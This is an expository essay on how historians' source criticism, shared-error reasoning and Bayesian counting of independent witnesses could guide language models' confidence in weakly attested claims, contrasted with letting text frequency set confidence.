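# Teaching language models to weigh how well attested a claim is

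## What attestation is, and how a language model comes to hold a claim

The attestation of a claim is the support it has from the sources that report it. It depends on how many sources there are, how good they are, how close they were to the event and whether they are independent of one another. Historians grade claims this way through source criticism, a method for deciding what a source is, where its author got the information and how far to believe it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn most of what they can state about the world from text collected on the web, and nobody grades that text claim by claim. The open question is whether the historians' rules can guide how confident a model should be in a poorly attested claim.

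Consider the invented claim "The footbridge in the village of Tarnholt fell in the flood of March 1911." In one version, forty web pages contain this sentence. A hobbyist put it on a blog in 2009 without naming a source, a tourism site copied the blog, a genealogy forum copied the tourism site, and the copying continued down to a few quiz pages. In the other version, there are only three documents: a schoolteacher's letter to her sister, a railway inspector's logbook and a farmer's insurance claim. The three writers never met, and each saw the broken bridge.

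The version with three documents is much better attested. If the blogger was wrong, all forty pages are wrong, whereas the letter, the logbook and the insurance claim can all be wrong only if three people separately made the same mistake. Two sources are independent if neither took the claim from the other or from a shared origin. Sources who have never met may still not be independent. If the teacher and the inspector had both heard about the bridge from the same constable, and neither had gone to look, their two reports would provide about as much evidence as one.

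Lineage is the path from an original observation to a report, through copies and retellings. The lineage of a quiz page runs back through the forum and the tourism site to the blog, and can't be traced further because nobody knows what the blogger had read. Provenance is the record of a text's author, publisher, address and date, and of what it was copied from. Historians use provenance to reconstruct lineage, and they have to guess where the record is sparse.

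Copying on this scale is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a near-duplicate detector over 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. That is a lower bound, since the sample holds only about 28% of the full collection and many articles have their near-copies outside it. They also labelled 150 of the linked pairs, using an AI assistant to draft the labels. Of these, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 were articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, and 22 were other syndicated material. Another 27 were false matches caused by boilerplate such as login pages. A casual reader would recognise an agency story that appears in many places as a single story, but would probably miss the articles shared within a newspaper group, which are no more independent.

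### Two routes from the web to an answer

A developer builds a language model by training it to predict text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over the whole body of text, training reduces the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to document x.

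Suppose the web holds both sets of Tarnholt documents, and the forty pages give the year as 1911 while the three eyewitnesses give 1912, in otherwise identical wording. With no other information, the loss is lowest when the model gives 1911 a probability of 40/43, or about 93%, because the formula doesn't account for which documents were copied from others.

This toy case leaves out several things, including deduplication. Builders of training corpora often remove near-identical documents, so forty verbatim copies may be reduced to one, though reworded copies can escape removal. The detector that Metales and colleagues used matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that a language model rewrote for the study.

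Models also do more than count how often a claim appears. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) covers models trained on mathematics problems that each appear twice, once with the correct solution and once with a corrupted one. A model that only matched frequencies would score exactly 50%, yet models trained on contradictory text tend to prefer the correct answer. This may be because correct solutions in mathematics follow common rules, unlike plain facts such as the year a footbridge fell. Even for plain facts, according to *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training data, frequency alone does not determine which ones a model learns and forgets, and when a fact first appears in training may matter too.

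Standard training text also isn't labelled with its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) contrasts people, who adjust their reading to the source, with models, which process all content as "equivalent samples". A model is trained on jokes about the Apple executive Tim Cook in the same way as on biographies of him. Developers often have the address of each page, since most corpora derive from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, but they normally train on the text without it. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of training on news with location labels, points out that omitting the address also removes the identity of the outlet and often its country.

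Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) point out in *The SMeL Test*, a benchmark of media literacy for language models, that a model trained this way has to tell kinds of source apart mainly by style. Training also seldom presents two documents on the same subject together, so to spot a contradiction the model must rely on knowledge already in its weights, which is itself "not cleanly attributed".

The chain from the claim back to the blogger therefore breaks early when a model learns the claim through training. From the forty pages, the model gains parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its weights without looking anything up. Here, that knowledge is a raised probability of "1911" after words about the Tarnholt footbridge. The weights don't contain a list of the pages' addresses. If a user asks where the date comes from and the training text didn't name a source, the model can only predict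 what a plausible source would look like.

The other route is retrieval, in which an assistant with a search tool fetches pages and places them in the model's prompt when it answers. Each page usually comes with its address, and often with a date and a byline, so the model could notice that a dozen of them credit the tourism site. But many copies credit nobody, so the pages show only part of the claim's lineage. Metales and colleagues could not recover the lineage of their articles even with outlets, dates and full texts. They group similar articles into what they call a chain, and they warn that a chain is only a cluster of near-duplicates. If two newspapers each condense the same press release and a third outlet reprints one of their versions, all three end up in a single chain that does not show who took what from whom. The method also misses outlets that agree to publish the same falsehood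 without copying each other's text.

A claim with a single origin can spread this way very fast. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye disease called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing it as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and that Gemini and ChatGPT also treated it as real. Some scientists cited the preprints, although at least one preprint stated outright that the whole paper was made up. A few weeks is a short time for a claim to pass through training into a released model, so the chatbots probably relied heavily on retrieval.

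*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests the two routes separately. Models must answer one set of questions, whose answers appear in Wikipedia, from their weights, and another set using a search tool. In December 2025, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from its weights and 73.2% with search, Gemini 3 Pro 76.4% and 83.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.2% and 63.9%. Because the two sets contain different questions, the gaps do not measure how much search helps, but they do show that a model's skill on one route is a poor guide to its skill on the other.

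### Confidence and calibration

Asking how confident a model should be requires a way to measure its confidence. There are at least three ways, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists as follows.

Token probability is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. If "1911" consists of the tokens "19" and "11", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the answer has a probability of 0.72. Stated confidence is a figure, such as "80%", that the model writes when asked. The third signal is behaviour, especially verbal hedges such as "probably" and "I think". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) provides a dataset in which people assigned confidence scores to such phrases, so "probably" might correspond to 70%, for example. Some phrases also point to a source. *Reliable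 and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists "Wikipedia says..." among the markers that researchers have studied for their effect on a model's confidence.

The three signals can disagree. A model may assign "1911" a probability of 0.72 but write that it is certain, and most users see only what it writes.

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often its answers are right. When a calibrated model is 70% confident in its answers, 70 in every 100 are correct, just as it should rain on 70 of every 100 days for which a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Researchers commonly use two measures of calibration.

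Expected calibration error is a weighted average of the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin is weighted by that bin's share of the answers. If a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, the gap is 0.15 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

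The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

The difference between expected calibration error and the Brier score matters for weakly attested claims. Suppose 100 claims rest on copies of one page and 50 of them are true, while another 100 rest on independent witnesses and 90 of them are true. A model that assigns 70% to all 200 has an expected calibration error of zero, though it has learned nothing about attestation. A model that assigns 50% to the copied claims and 90% to the witnessed ones also has an error of zero. Only the Brier score, where lower is better, separates them, with 0.21 for the first model and 0.17 for the second.

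Models fresh from training on raw text tend to be fairly well calibrated, at least on multiple-choice questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If scaling all of a model's higher probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss, the loss has not yet reached its minimum, so training tends to remove that kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. But the proof assumes that the text is free of errors. If the text repeats a blogger's mistake forty times, a model can fit the text perfectly and still be confidently wrong.

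The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant usually makes calibration worse, even as accuracy improves. Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores higher on average if it guesses. Few developers publish calibration figures outside specialist research. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

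### Rare claims and badly supported claims

We may doubt an answer because the claim is rare, meaning that few documents mention it, or because it is badly supported, meaning that the documents that mention it give little reason to believe it. These reasons are easy to confuse, but a rare claim can be well supported. Kalai and colleagues mention birthdays that appear just once in the training text, in an obituary. A family's notice is a good source for a birthday, even if no other document mentions it.

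Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, measured this contrast in Dolma, an open training corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. They estimated that about 46,000 of its documents support the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism, but found only 12 that give the meaning of the hospital abbreviation AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable"). Doctors use the abbreviation often (10,766 times in one collection of discharge notes) and its meaning is undisputed, yet every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong. The pages supporting the vaccine claim and eleven similar claims were mostly commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, with very little peer-reviewed research.

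The remedies also differ. A model that makes mistakes with AVSS needs more training text containing the abbreviation, or a way to look it up. More web text of the same kind would not correct the vaccine claim and might reinforce it. Yet a reader can't tell from a low token probability, or a "probably", whether the claim was rare in the training text or appeared often alongside good evidence against it.

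There are five views on what should set a model's confidence in a weakly attested claim. The first, the historians' rules, holds that confidence should rise with the number of independent witnesses close to the event, however many pages repeat them. The second, trusting frequency, bases confidence on the amount of text behind a claim, on the assumption that people repeat true things more often than false ones. The third, training on sources, would show the model where each document comes from during training, so that its weights come to reflect who reports what. The fourth, weighing sources when answering, leaves the weights alone and relies on the model to judge the pages in its prompt, where it can see their addresses and dates. The fifth doubts that the historians' rules transfer, because they presuppose identifiable authors and traceable copies, which the web often does not provide. People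 argue for some of these views in print, notably the historians' rules and training on sources. Others are closer to working practice. Standard training relies on frequency unless someone intervenes, and assistants with a search tool already have to weigh sources every time they answer.

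## The case for the historians' rules

A historian who reads the same statement in ten documents doesn't yet know whether ten people saw the event or only one, and source criticism is largely a way of finding out. The case for applying it to language models rests on the practice of historians, who wrote down their rules in the nineteenth century, and on a short argument in probability theory that leads to much the same rules.

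### Ranke and the manuals

Leopold Ranke was a German schoolteacher when he published his first book in 1824, with an appendix on the writers that other historians of the period relied on. Eskildsen (2019), in *Leopold Von Ranke (1795–1886)*, describes the appendix's longest chapter, on the history of Italy by the Florentine statesman Francesco Guicciardini. Ranke began with Guicciardini's life and ambitions, then asked which events he could have witnessed. The history opens in 1492, when Guicciardini was ten, so it has value as a source only from the 1510s, when he entered the service of the Medici family. Even for those years, Ranke separated what Guicciardini had seen from what others had told him. The borrowed passages were still useful, because Ranke could compare them with the originals to see how Guicciardini treated his material. He found that speeches later historians had copied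 as authentic were inaccurate reworkings, and that some were invented. Ranke decided that Guicciardini had been "unfaithful to history" and no longer trusted him.

Ranke never turned this into general rules. Braw (2011), in *Original Knowledge and True Enlightenment*, thinks that the textbook picture of Ranke as the founder of a method is mistaken and that he sought out eyewitnesses mainly because their accounts preserved the "life" of the past.

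The rules come from later handbooks. Bernheim (1903), in *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode und der Geschichtsphilosophie*, defines the task of criticism as judging whether the data in the sources, and the events they point to, are factual. In external criticism, the historian decides whether to admit a source as a witness at all. Langlois and Seignobos (1898), in *Introduction to the Study of History*, set out a full procedure. Martha Howell and Walter Prevenier's *From Reliable Sources* (2001) condenses the two manuals into seven rules. One is that an account should not be accepted just because most sources give it. Another is that historians can consider an event proved if all the sources agree. This second rule is looser than the original, since Langlois and Seignobos tell the reader not to draw that inference until the sources have been shown to be independent.

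### The procedure

The historian first establishes who wrote a document, where, and when. Langlois and Seignobos call a document "good for nothing" if none of this is known. A signature creates only a presumption of authorship, as the mathematician Michel Chasles learned after buying signed letters by Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene from the forger Vrain-Lucas. The French medievalist Marc Bloch, in *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*, describes how the letters came to support one another very well, although Vrain-Lucas had forged them all. Chasles presented letters in which Pascal stated the law of gravitation before Newton. An English scholar objected that they relied on measurements made years after Pascal's death, so Vrain-Lucas forged letters in which Galileo supplied the figures. When the same critic pointed out that Galileo was already blind by the date of one of them, another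 letter appeared, according to which Galileo had only just lost his sight.

The next question is where the author got the information. Einhard, who wrote a life of Charlemagne in the ninth century, took parts of his portrait from Suetonius's description of the emperor Augustus. Those passages are not evidence about Charlemagne, and Bloch remarks that no witness is left for them at all. Langlois and Seignobos praise the custom among German and English editors of printing borrowed passages in smaller type than original ones. Readers can see at a glance that a famous chronicle such as the *Flores historiarum* consists almost entirely of two earlier writers' work.

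Once historians know which witnesses borrowed their accounts from others, they discard the borrowers. Bloch's example is Marbot, an officer under Napoleon, who claimed in his memoirs to have crossed the flooded Danube by boat one night in May 1809 to capture some Austrian soldiers. Two of his contemporaries, Pelet and Ségur, tell a similar story, but Ségur more or less copied Pelet, and Pelet was a friend of Marbot's who had surely heard him tell it. That leaves Marbot as the only witness to his own exploit, and other evidence contradicts him. The armies' records put the Austrians that night on the opposite bank from where he says he found them, and Napoleon's letters show that the river had not yet risen. When Marbot applied for promotion seven weeks later, he did not mention the exploit.

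For each witness who remains, the historian judges how close they were to the event and what motives they had. Langlois and Seignobos give two lists of questions for this. The first list covers honesty, including whether a document's author stood to gain, had to fit the facts to an official form, favoured a party, was vain, wanted to please the public or was embellishing for literary effect. The second covers accuracy, including whether the author could see and hear properly, was paying attention, and was reporting something that a person can observe directly. They give most weight to when the author wrote the observation down, and they treat memoirs written years later as second-hand documents even if the author was there. If the author relied on an informant, the historian asks the same questions about the informant, and so on back to the first observer. Historians don't trust a statement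 more because it is vivid, since vivid detail is easy to invent or to borrow from another story. They do give some credit to a statement that damages its author, but they have to know what the author would have found damaging. For example, a modern reader might take Charles IX of France's claim that he organised the Massacre of St Bartholomew for a confession, when it was a false boast.

They apply these questions to each statement separately, and object to sorting authors into trustworthy and suspect. Bloch agrees. He would believe a doctor about the patient more readily than about the furniture in the sickroom, which the doctor had probably only glanced at. By this standard, Ranke went too far when he dismissed Guicciardini entirely. The same objection would apply to giving a whole website a single trust score.

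The historian compares and counts statements only at this point. If two statements contradict each other, the historian should not split the difference. When one person says that two and two make four and another says five, the answer is not four and a half. If the statements agree, Langlois and Seignobos count the agreement as evidence because "errors are personal and tend to diverge". They trust partial agreement more than complete agreement. Two people who watched the same battle from different places will agree on a few points and differ on the rest, so accounts that match in every detail probably share an origin. In doubtful cases, they require proof that the accounts are independent.

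Often there is only one statement about an event, and then they allow the historian to write "Thucydides states" and nothing stronger. They complain that historians seldom follow this rule. The wars of the Medes, which only Herodotus describes, cause less argument than the French Revolution, which hundreds of contemporaries described in conflicting ways, so the worse-attested events look more certain. The same can happen in web text, where a claim with a single origin may go uncontradicted however many pages repeat it.

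### The shared-error rule

None of this works unless historians can recognise copies, and people who copy seldom admit it. The main tool comes from editing manuscripts. Langlois and Seignobos imagine twenty copies of a lost text, of which eighteen have reading A and two have reading B. If a scribe made seventeen of the eighteen from the remaining one, A has the support of only one manuscript, even though it would win a vote. Editors detect such copying by looking for shared errors. Scribes working separately from a sound original would not all make the same mistakes in the same places, so copies with the same odd mistake must descend from one another or from a common ancestor that contained it. Editors use these errors to group the copies into families and draw a family tree, called a stemma.

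Shared errors are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct readings. Suppose a scribe makes a particular slip once in a thousand times. Two scribes working independently will both make it once in a million times. If one faithfully copies the other, both texts will contain it once in a thousand times, because only the first scribe has to slip. The shared slip is therefore a thousand times more likely if there was copying. A correct reading would almost always appear in both texts either way, so it is almost no evidence of copying.

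A shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying when the mistake is easy to make. The Roman playwright Terence used the very rare word *raptio*, and Bloch notes that two scribes replaced it with the familiar *ratio*, which makes no sense there. Each could have done so without seeing the other's work. If half of all scribes would make that change, finding it in two copies favours copying by a factor of only two. Shared phrases can also be weak evidence, because medieval notaries used stock wording and only unusual expressions can identify an author. Scribes sometimes also compared several copies and picked the readings they liked, so the resulting manuscript has more than one parent and no obvious place on the family tree.

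Coincidences can be remarkable, too. Giovanni Colombini founded the Jesuates and Ignatius of Loyola founded the Jesuits. Both turned to religion after reading lives of the saints, both died on a 31 July, and popes named Clement dissolved both orders. A future scholar with few records might conclude that they were the same man. Bloch puts the chance of matching dates and papal names at about 1 in 157,000. But he squares 1/365, which gives the chance that both men die on a date chosen in advance. The chance that the two dates match is 1/365, so the combined figure is about 1 in 430. The correction strengthens his point that historians should not conclude much from one or two coincidences.

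A common origin can also lie outside the texts. The historian Lea studied the trial of the Templars, a medieval military order, and noticed that prisoners from different houses confessed to the same crimes when the same inquisitor questioned them. Prisoners from the same house who faced different inquisitors gave confessions that did not match, so the inquisitors had evidently dictated the answers.

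The rule is attractive for web text because errors survive the kind of rewording that defeated the near-duplicate detector of Metales and colleagues. A rewritten page about the Tarnholt footbridge would still give the wrong year. But it is hard to know that the year is wrong. A wrong year is also a fairly ordinary mistake, so a strange detail, such as a misspelt engineer's name, would be much better evidence of copying.

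### Three Gospels, one source

New Testament scholars use the same reasoning in the criterion of multiple attestation, which F. C. Burkitt introduced in 1906. A saying or act of Jesus is more likely to be historical if several independent sources report it. The Synoptic Gospels (Matthew, Mark and Luke) share many stories, often in nearly the same words. The most common explanation is that Matthew and Luke both drew on Mark and on a lost collection of sayings that scholars call Q, so a story found in all three may have only one source.

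The story of Jesus and the rich young man appears in Matthew, Mark and Luke and nowhere else in the New Testament. Since Matthew and Luke took it from Mark, it has one source. The Lord's Prayer appears in Matthew and Luke, but both probably took it from Q, so it also has one source. The prohibition of divorce is better attested, since it appears in Mark, Q and a letter of Paul.

Small slips help show who copied whom. Mark calls the ruler Herod Antipas a king, although his title was tetrarch. Matthew uses the right title at the start of the story of John the Baptist's death but, a few verses later, calls Herod "the king", as Mark does. The most likely explanation is that Matthew was correcting Mark's text and lost concentration.

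The number of independent sources depends on which Gospel writers used which. Some scholars think that Luke used Matthew directly and that Q never existed, in which case the prohibition of divorce has two independent sources instead of three. In an older theory, Matthew wrote first, and Mark and Luke used his Gospel. Under any of these theories, a story found in all three Gospels may have only one source. Even if historians knew exactly how the Gospels were related, multiple attestation would show only that a saying is older than the accounts that record it, not that Jesus said it. Early Christians could have invented the saying soon after his death, and it could then have reached several writers who never read one another.

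### Chains of transmitters

Muslim scholars of hadith, the reports of what the prophet Muhammad said and did, worked with texts that came with a chain of names (the *isnad*) recording who passed each report on, in the form "A told me that B told him that C heard the Prophet say". European historians usually have to reconstruct this lineage from clues. Langlois and Seignobos mention such chains as proof that tracing a statement back to its observer is at least conceivable, though they add that European documents rarely allow it.

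Hadith scholars compiled biographical dictionaries of the transmitters, recording when and where they lived, who taught them and whether they were known for honesty and a good memory. For each link in a chain of transmitters, a scholar can use these to check whether the two people could have met and whether one of them tended to leave out the names of unreliable informants. A hadith is sound (*sahih*) if the chain has no gaps, everyone in it was upright and accurate, and the report neither conflicts with better authorities nor has a hidden defect. It is fair (*hasan*) if a transmitter's memory was slightly less good, and weak (*da'if*) if the chain has a gap or a discredited member. A second chain can raise a weak report to fair if the problem was poor memory, but not if it was lying. This makes sense because two forgetful people are unlikely to misremember in the same way, while liars may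 have copied each other or had the same motive.

The scholars also graded reports by the number of transmitters at every stage of the chain. A *mutawatir* report has so many at each stage that they could not all have agreed on a falsehood. The well-known saying that actions are judged by intentions doesn't qualify, because the many people who passed it on all got it from one man, Yahya ibn Sa'id, and before him the chain runs through single individuals back to the Prophet. Scholars grade it as sound because they trust each of those individuals, and the number of later transmitters doesn't affect the grade. Some modern historians, notably Joseph Schacht, have argued that later scholars invented or improved many of the early links, so the chain itself also has to be checked.

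### The argument from probability

These traditions developed with little contact, which suggests that they rest on a general principle. The proposed explanation is that they are informal versions of Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

Let H be the claim, and let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be three reports of it. The odds for H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. According to Bayes's theorem,

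odds after the reports = odds before × P(E₁, E₂, E₃ | H) / P(E₁, E₂, E₃ | not H),

where P(E | H) is the probability of the reports if the claim is true. Now suppose the witnesses are independent in the following sense: once we know whether H is true, learning what one of them wrote tells us nothing more about what the others wrote. The probability of all three reports is then the product of their separate probabilities, both if H is true and if it is false. The large fraction splits into three smaller ones. Each is a likelihood ratio, L = P(E | H) / P(E | not H), which measures how much likelier that witness is to make the report if it is true. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition:

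log-odds after = log-odds before + log L₁ + log L₂ + log L₃.

So evidence from independent witnesses adds up on the log-odds scale.

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9, and each witness is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Three independent witnesses multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which brings them to 64 to 9, a probability of about 0.88. In natural logarithms, the log-odds start at −2.20, and each witness adds 1.39.

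If there is one witness and two copies, the first report multiplies the odds by 4. A scribe who copies whatever is on the desk is as likely to copy a false report as a true one, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds at 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. Someone who checks a report before repeating it does add evidence, which is why Langlois and Seignobos ask whether the other observers of an event reviewed a joint account or just let one of them write it.

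Mistaking copies for witnesses quickly leads to large errors. A reader who treated forty copies as forty independent witnesses of this quality would multiply the odds by 4 forty times and be practically certain of the claim, when its probability is still 0.31.

Proximity and motive also affect the size of L. A careful observer who wrote on the same day might have a ratio of 20, and someone recalling the event decades later a ratio of 2. Marbot would have told his story whether or not it was true, so his ratio is close to 1, and ten independent braggarts like him would add very little evidence. One witness with a ratio of 64 provides as much evidence as three independent witnesses with ratios of 4. "Count the independent witnesses" is therefore shorthand for adding up the evidence each one provides.

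### Partly dependent sources

Many sources are only partly independent of each other. Two reporters, for example, may attend the same press conference and write their own articles. How much the agreement between sources supports a claim depends on whether their errors are independent. Bloch gives the example of three historians who work out how prices changed in the past from different account books. If their curves agree, he trusts the result, because careless entries and untypical prices in different books are unlikely to skew the curves in the same direction every time. But three weighings on scales with the same fault will also agree, and all three will be wrong.

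There is a simple formula for this. Suppose k sources each estimate some quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If each error has variance σ², the average of the k estimates has an error variance of σ²[1 + (k − 1)r]/k. The average of n fully independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the k sources are worth:

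n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. As the number of sources k grows, the equivalent number n approaches 1/r, so at that correlation no number of sources is equivalent to more than two independent ones.

| Correlation of errors | Worth of 10 sources | Worth of 40 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | none |
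| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates but only a rule of thumb for claims that are either true or false, where n replaces the number of witnesses in the log-odds sum. In the example above, ten sources correlated at 0.5 would raise the probability from 0.10 to about 0.58, whereas ten independent ones would raise it above 0.9999. Even a modest correlation removes most of the value of a long list of sources, and going from ten sources to forty then hardly helps.

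### Bayesian accounts of history

Aviezer Tucker, in *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004), presents historical reasoning in general as Bayesian. Historians, he argues, start from similarities between pieces of evidence and ask whether a common cause explains them better than separate causes. They then work out what that cause was, such as an event that several people witnessed or a text that several people copied. He finds the same pattern in textual criticism, comparative linguistics and evolutionary biology. Bloch had already singled out linguistics as the branch of history closest to a pure calculation of chances. Nothing about the sound "tu" makes it suitable for addressing another person, so when French, Italian, Spanish and Romanian all use it that way, and share many other arbitrary features, they must have a common ancestor. A single match proves nothing because it can be an accident,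 as it is with "bad", which means the same in English and Persian.

Richard Carrier goes further in *Proving History* (2012), arguing that every sound historical method reduces to Bayes's theorem. In a later book he used the theorem to put the probability that Jesus existed at one in three at best. Critics, including the New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman, point out that the philosopher Richard Swinburne used the same theorem to conclude that Jesus very probably rose from the dead. The theorem can't settle such a dispute, because the answers depend on the priors and likelihood ratios each author puts in. Other philosophers describe historical reasoning without numbers. C. Behan McCullagh, for example, sees it largely as a search for the hypothesis that explains the most evidence with the fewest new assumptions.

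Bloch's own view falls between these positions. He thought that most problems of historical criticism are problems of probability, but that even the subtlest calculation cannot solve them. The theory of chance assumes unbiased outcomes, whereas human testimony is nearly always skewed by influences nobody can quantify, such as a society's fondness for a certain word or story. He still valued probability theory as a way to analyse and improve one's reasoning.

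This objection is right about the precision of the numbers, but the main conclusions don't need much precision. Whether a witness's ratio is 3 or 6, a mechanical copy still adds nothing, and a second, equally good independent witness still adds as much as the first. A language model also can't avoid numbers as a historian can, because it assigns a probability to every answer it might give. The Bayesian argument doesn't prove that historians apply the rules well. They rarely learn the true answer afterwards, so unlike weather forecasters, they have no record of how often their judgments were right.

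### Counting origins

A model should count the origins of a claim instead of the pages that make it. It should estimate how many separate observations lie behind those pages, weight each one by proximity and motive, and add the weights.

For the Tarnholt footbridge, suppose the flood happened in either 1911 or 1912, both years are equally likely initially, and each original source is four times as likely to give the right year as the wrong one. The forty pages for 1911 have one origin and the eyewitness documents for 1912 have three, so the odds are 64 to 4 in favour of 1912, a probability of about 94%. Matching the frequency of the text gave 93% for 1911. The farmer's insurance claim is a good test of judging statements one at a time, because he had a reason to exaggerate his losses but hardly any reason to give the wrong year.

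A model would have to depart from Langlois and Seignobos in one respect. They treat agreement as inconclusive until someone has shown that the sources are independent. That rule is sensible for deciding what to print as established fact, but a model that used it to set probabilities would be underconfident whenever sources were independent but nobody could prove it. If the model can't tell whether three reports come from three witnesses or from one, its probability in the example above should lie between 0.31 and 0.88, depending on how likely copying is for that kind of text. Langlois and Seignobos themselves warned against excessive suspicion, citing the Jesuit scholar Hardouin, who attributed the works of Virgil and Horace to medieval monks.

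When every source for a claim leads back to one origin, the model can follow the historians' rule and name that origin, as in "a 2009 blog post gives the year as 1911, without citing a source". This tells the user why the answer is uncertain, which "probably 1911" would not. Researchers can also test whether a model follows the rule. Adding thirty more copies of a page should leave its confidence almost unchanged, and adding one independent eyewitness account should raise it.

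## The case for letting frequency set confidence

Ordinary training already ties a model's confidence to the amount of text behind a claim, and there is a serious case for leaving it that way. Claims that many people repeat are mostly true, and models recall them best. Most of the remaining errors involve rare claims, where a model can estimate its own uncertainty and answer "I don't know" without anyone finding out who first made the claim. This approach also takes little work, while nobody could check every statement in a corpus of trillions of tokens as closely as Bloch checked Marbot's story.

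### Why repetition can be evidence

The historians' rules give a copy no weight because a scribe copies whatever is on the desk. But people on the web choose what to repeat, and if they choose true claims slightly more often than false ones, each repetition is weak evidence. In the earlier example, a claim started with odds of 1 to 9, each witness multiplied them by 4, and three independent eyewitnesses raised the probability to 88%. Suppose instead that there is one witness and that 39 other people then repeat the claim, each using their own judgement and each 10% more likely to repeat it if it is true. Together, the 39 repetitions multiply the odds by 1.1³⁹, or about 41, and the probability rises to 95%.

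So the two views disagree partly about how people copy. The calculation fails if the 39 people share a reason for believing the story. A bridge falling in a flood sounds plausible to everybody, so if none of them has checked a local newspaper, their decisions to repeat the story are highly correlated and together provide little more evidence than one decision would.

Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, offer some of the best evidence that claims are more likely to be true when they are attested more often. They took 700 sentences from answers to factual questions, counted how often the subject and object of each sentence appear near each other in Wikipedia, and checked the sentences by hand. Only 24% were correct when the pair never appeared together, against 81% when it appeared at least 20 times. But Wikipedia suits this method, because its editors remove many unsupported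 claims and it contains few copies of the same text. The count also ignores how the subject and object are related, so the false sentence "Einstein was born in Princeton" would probably score well, since Einstein lived there for years.

Fan and colleagues also used the counts to train models. Each sentence in a model's answer earned a reward between −0.2 (the pair never appears together) and +0.1 (it appears together at least 20 times), and the model earned a separate reward for a correct final answer. Accuracy rose for all six models on all five benchmarks, although the trained models had no access to the counts when answering. On PopQA, which mostly covers obscure subjects, the smallest Llama model went from 18.5% to 26.3%. It reached only 20.1% without the counts and 21.1% without the reward for correct answers, so the counts helped more when combined with that reward.

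### Counting the documents behind an answer

The standard demonstration that recall depends on frequency comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They ran an entity linker, a program that recognises the people, places and things named in a text, over 2.1 terabytes of training data. For each of a set of trivia questions, they then counted the documents that contain both the main entity in the question and the main entity in its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", every document that mentions both Dante and Florence counts as relevant.

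This count of relevant documents is a rough measure. In a manual check of one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. Even so, the count predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (adjustable weights), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, the number of documents mentioning only the question's entity, or only the answer's, did not predict accuracy, so the effect was not just that models do better on famous names.

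Kandpal and colleagues checked whether rare questions are simply harder, and found that people with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the rarest ones. To test for causation, they also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to 100 questions from each frequency band. This removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy on those questions fell sharply where there had been many relevant documents. It hardly changed where there had been few, because the first model had done badly on those too. The experiment shows that documents matter, but not whether a copy matters as much as an independent report, because the deletion removed both.

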